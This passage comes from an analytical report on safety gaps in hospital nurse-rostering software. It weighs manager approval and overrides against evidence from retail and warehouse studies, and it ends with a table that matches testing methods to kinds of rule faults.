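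Drake's figures show that an approved roster doesn't necessarily follow the rules. On some wards, managers approved rosters however many rules they broke, even though the software could count those breaches. These managers might be even less likely to stop a roster that breaks a rule the software doesn't contain. Or they may ignore warnings because so many are trivial, but still check carefully who is on duty on Saturday night. Drake's figures don't separate dangerous breaches from harmless ones.

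Approval also doesn't cover later changes to a roster. The optimizer in Taiwan guaranteed that its rosters would break no hard constraint, including one on rest between shifts, yet schedules after launch still averaged 0.7 breaches of the rest rules, down from 8.4. Later manual changes may explain the remaining breaches, and a change such as swapping two nurses can break an unwritten rule as easily as a written one.

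Even a careful manager will miss some problems. Suppose a missing rule causes one unsafe night in each four-week roster, and the manager notices it 80% of the time. The chance of catching it in all 13 of a year's rosters is 0.8^13, or about 5%. On average, 2.6 unsafe nights a year reach each ward, or about 49 across a hospital with 19 wards. The same manager might make almost no such mistakes when writing the roster by hand, because a person who fills the Saturday night shift is already thinking about who will work it.

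Evidence on how well people correct algorithms comes mostly from shops and warehouses, and it is mixed. In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, managers' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of a data-driven tool's decisions (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, 2020). By contrast, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) examines how store managers can raise productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. That setting is closer to a hospital ward, because the managers were changing staff schedules.

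The difference probably depends partly on why people intervene. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a study of workers who pack boxes for the Alibaba Group, distinguishes two reasons for ignoring the algorithm. Some workers had information it lacked and found a better solution, while others disliked its instructions or couldn't follow them precisely. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern for sales forecasts. Managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, but made them worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

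A ward manager who knows an unwritten safety rule has the kind of information that makes an override useful. But the same manager may also be under pressure to avoid paying for temporary staff or to please a senior colleague. The car-parts experiment measured overrides by profit, which is a poor guide to safety because an override that costs money but prevents a patient's death would count as a bad one.

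A tool that explains the schedule can help managers make better changes. In the user study in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025), employees revised an optimized schedule faster and better with an explanation tool than without it. But the study used the same tool to judge whether the revised schedule was feasible and efficient, so a change that made the schedule slightly less efficient to protect an unwritten rule would have counted as an error. Managers do need some understanding of how the software produces a schedule. Drake (2019), in *Dilemmas of e-rostering old and new*, argues that staff can't have more control over their rosters while complexity hides the algorithms. In a hospital, a list of who is on duty each night, with their experience, might help managers more than an explanation of the software's penalties.

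Employers can also limit managers' ability to override the software, which removes a safeguard. Amazon's warehouse managers repeatedly overrode an AI system for assigning staff, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which cites Business Insider. One manager complained that the system didn't account for individual workers' strengths and weaknesses. Others used loopholes to add staff hours. Amazon replied that these accounts reflect the limited experience of a few managers, and it reportedly plans stricter controls to reduce overrides. A hospital that did this would lose corrections based on safety rules as well as those based on favoritism, along with a record of where managers disagree with the software.

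A manager's approval partly makes up for a missing rule, but only if the manager knows the rule, can see that the schedule breaks it, and has the time and authority to change the schedule. Fewer managers may know these rules in the future, because those who have only approved rosters, and never made one, have had fewer chances to learn them.

### Matching the tests to the faults

In the table below, "evidence" means that at least one study, often from outside scheduling, is relevant to the answer. "Reasoning" means that the answer follows from how the test works.

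| Test | Omitted | Misbuilt | Underweighted | Overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Some, if the team thinks of the harm (evidence from the use of antibiotics) | Only if somebody then tests the software against the rule (reasoning) | Partly, by showing which harms are worst (reasoning) | Partly, by asking why a manager might set the rule aside (reasoning) |
| Stress schedules | Yes, if a changed objective leads the software to break the rule and a clinician notices (reasoning) | Yes, on the same conditions (reasoning) | Partly: changing the weights changes the rosters (evidence from Taiwan), but a clinician has to spot the danger (reasoning) | No (reasoning) |
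| Shadow running | Yes, if the situation comes up during the run (reasoning) | Yes, if the fault shows up in live data (evidence from a diagnostic model) | Sometimes, where the manager chooses differently (reasoning) | Yes, if the manager breaks a rule that the software keeps (reasoning) |
| Withheld rules | Measures how many the other methods find (evidence from tests of language models) | Only if the testers plant a programming error (reasoning) | Only if the testers plant a low weight (reasoning) | No (reasoning) |
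| Manager's approval | Some, if the manager knows the rule and can see the problem (evidence from shops and warehouses) | Some, on the same conditions (reasoning) | Some, on the same conditions (reasoning) | No, because managers can approve known breaches (evidence from British wards) |
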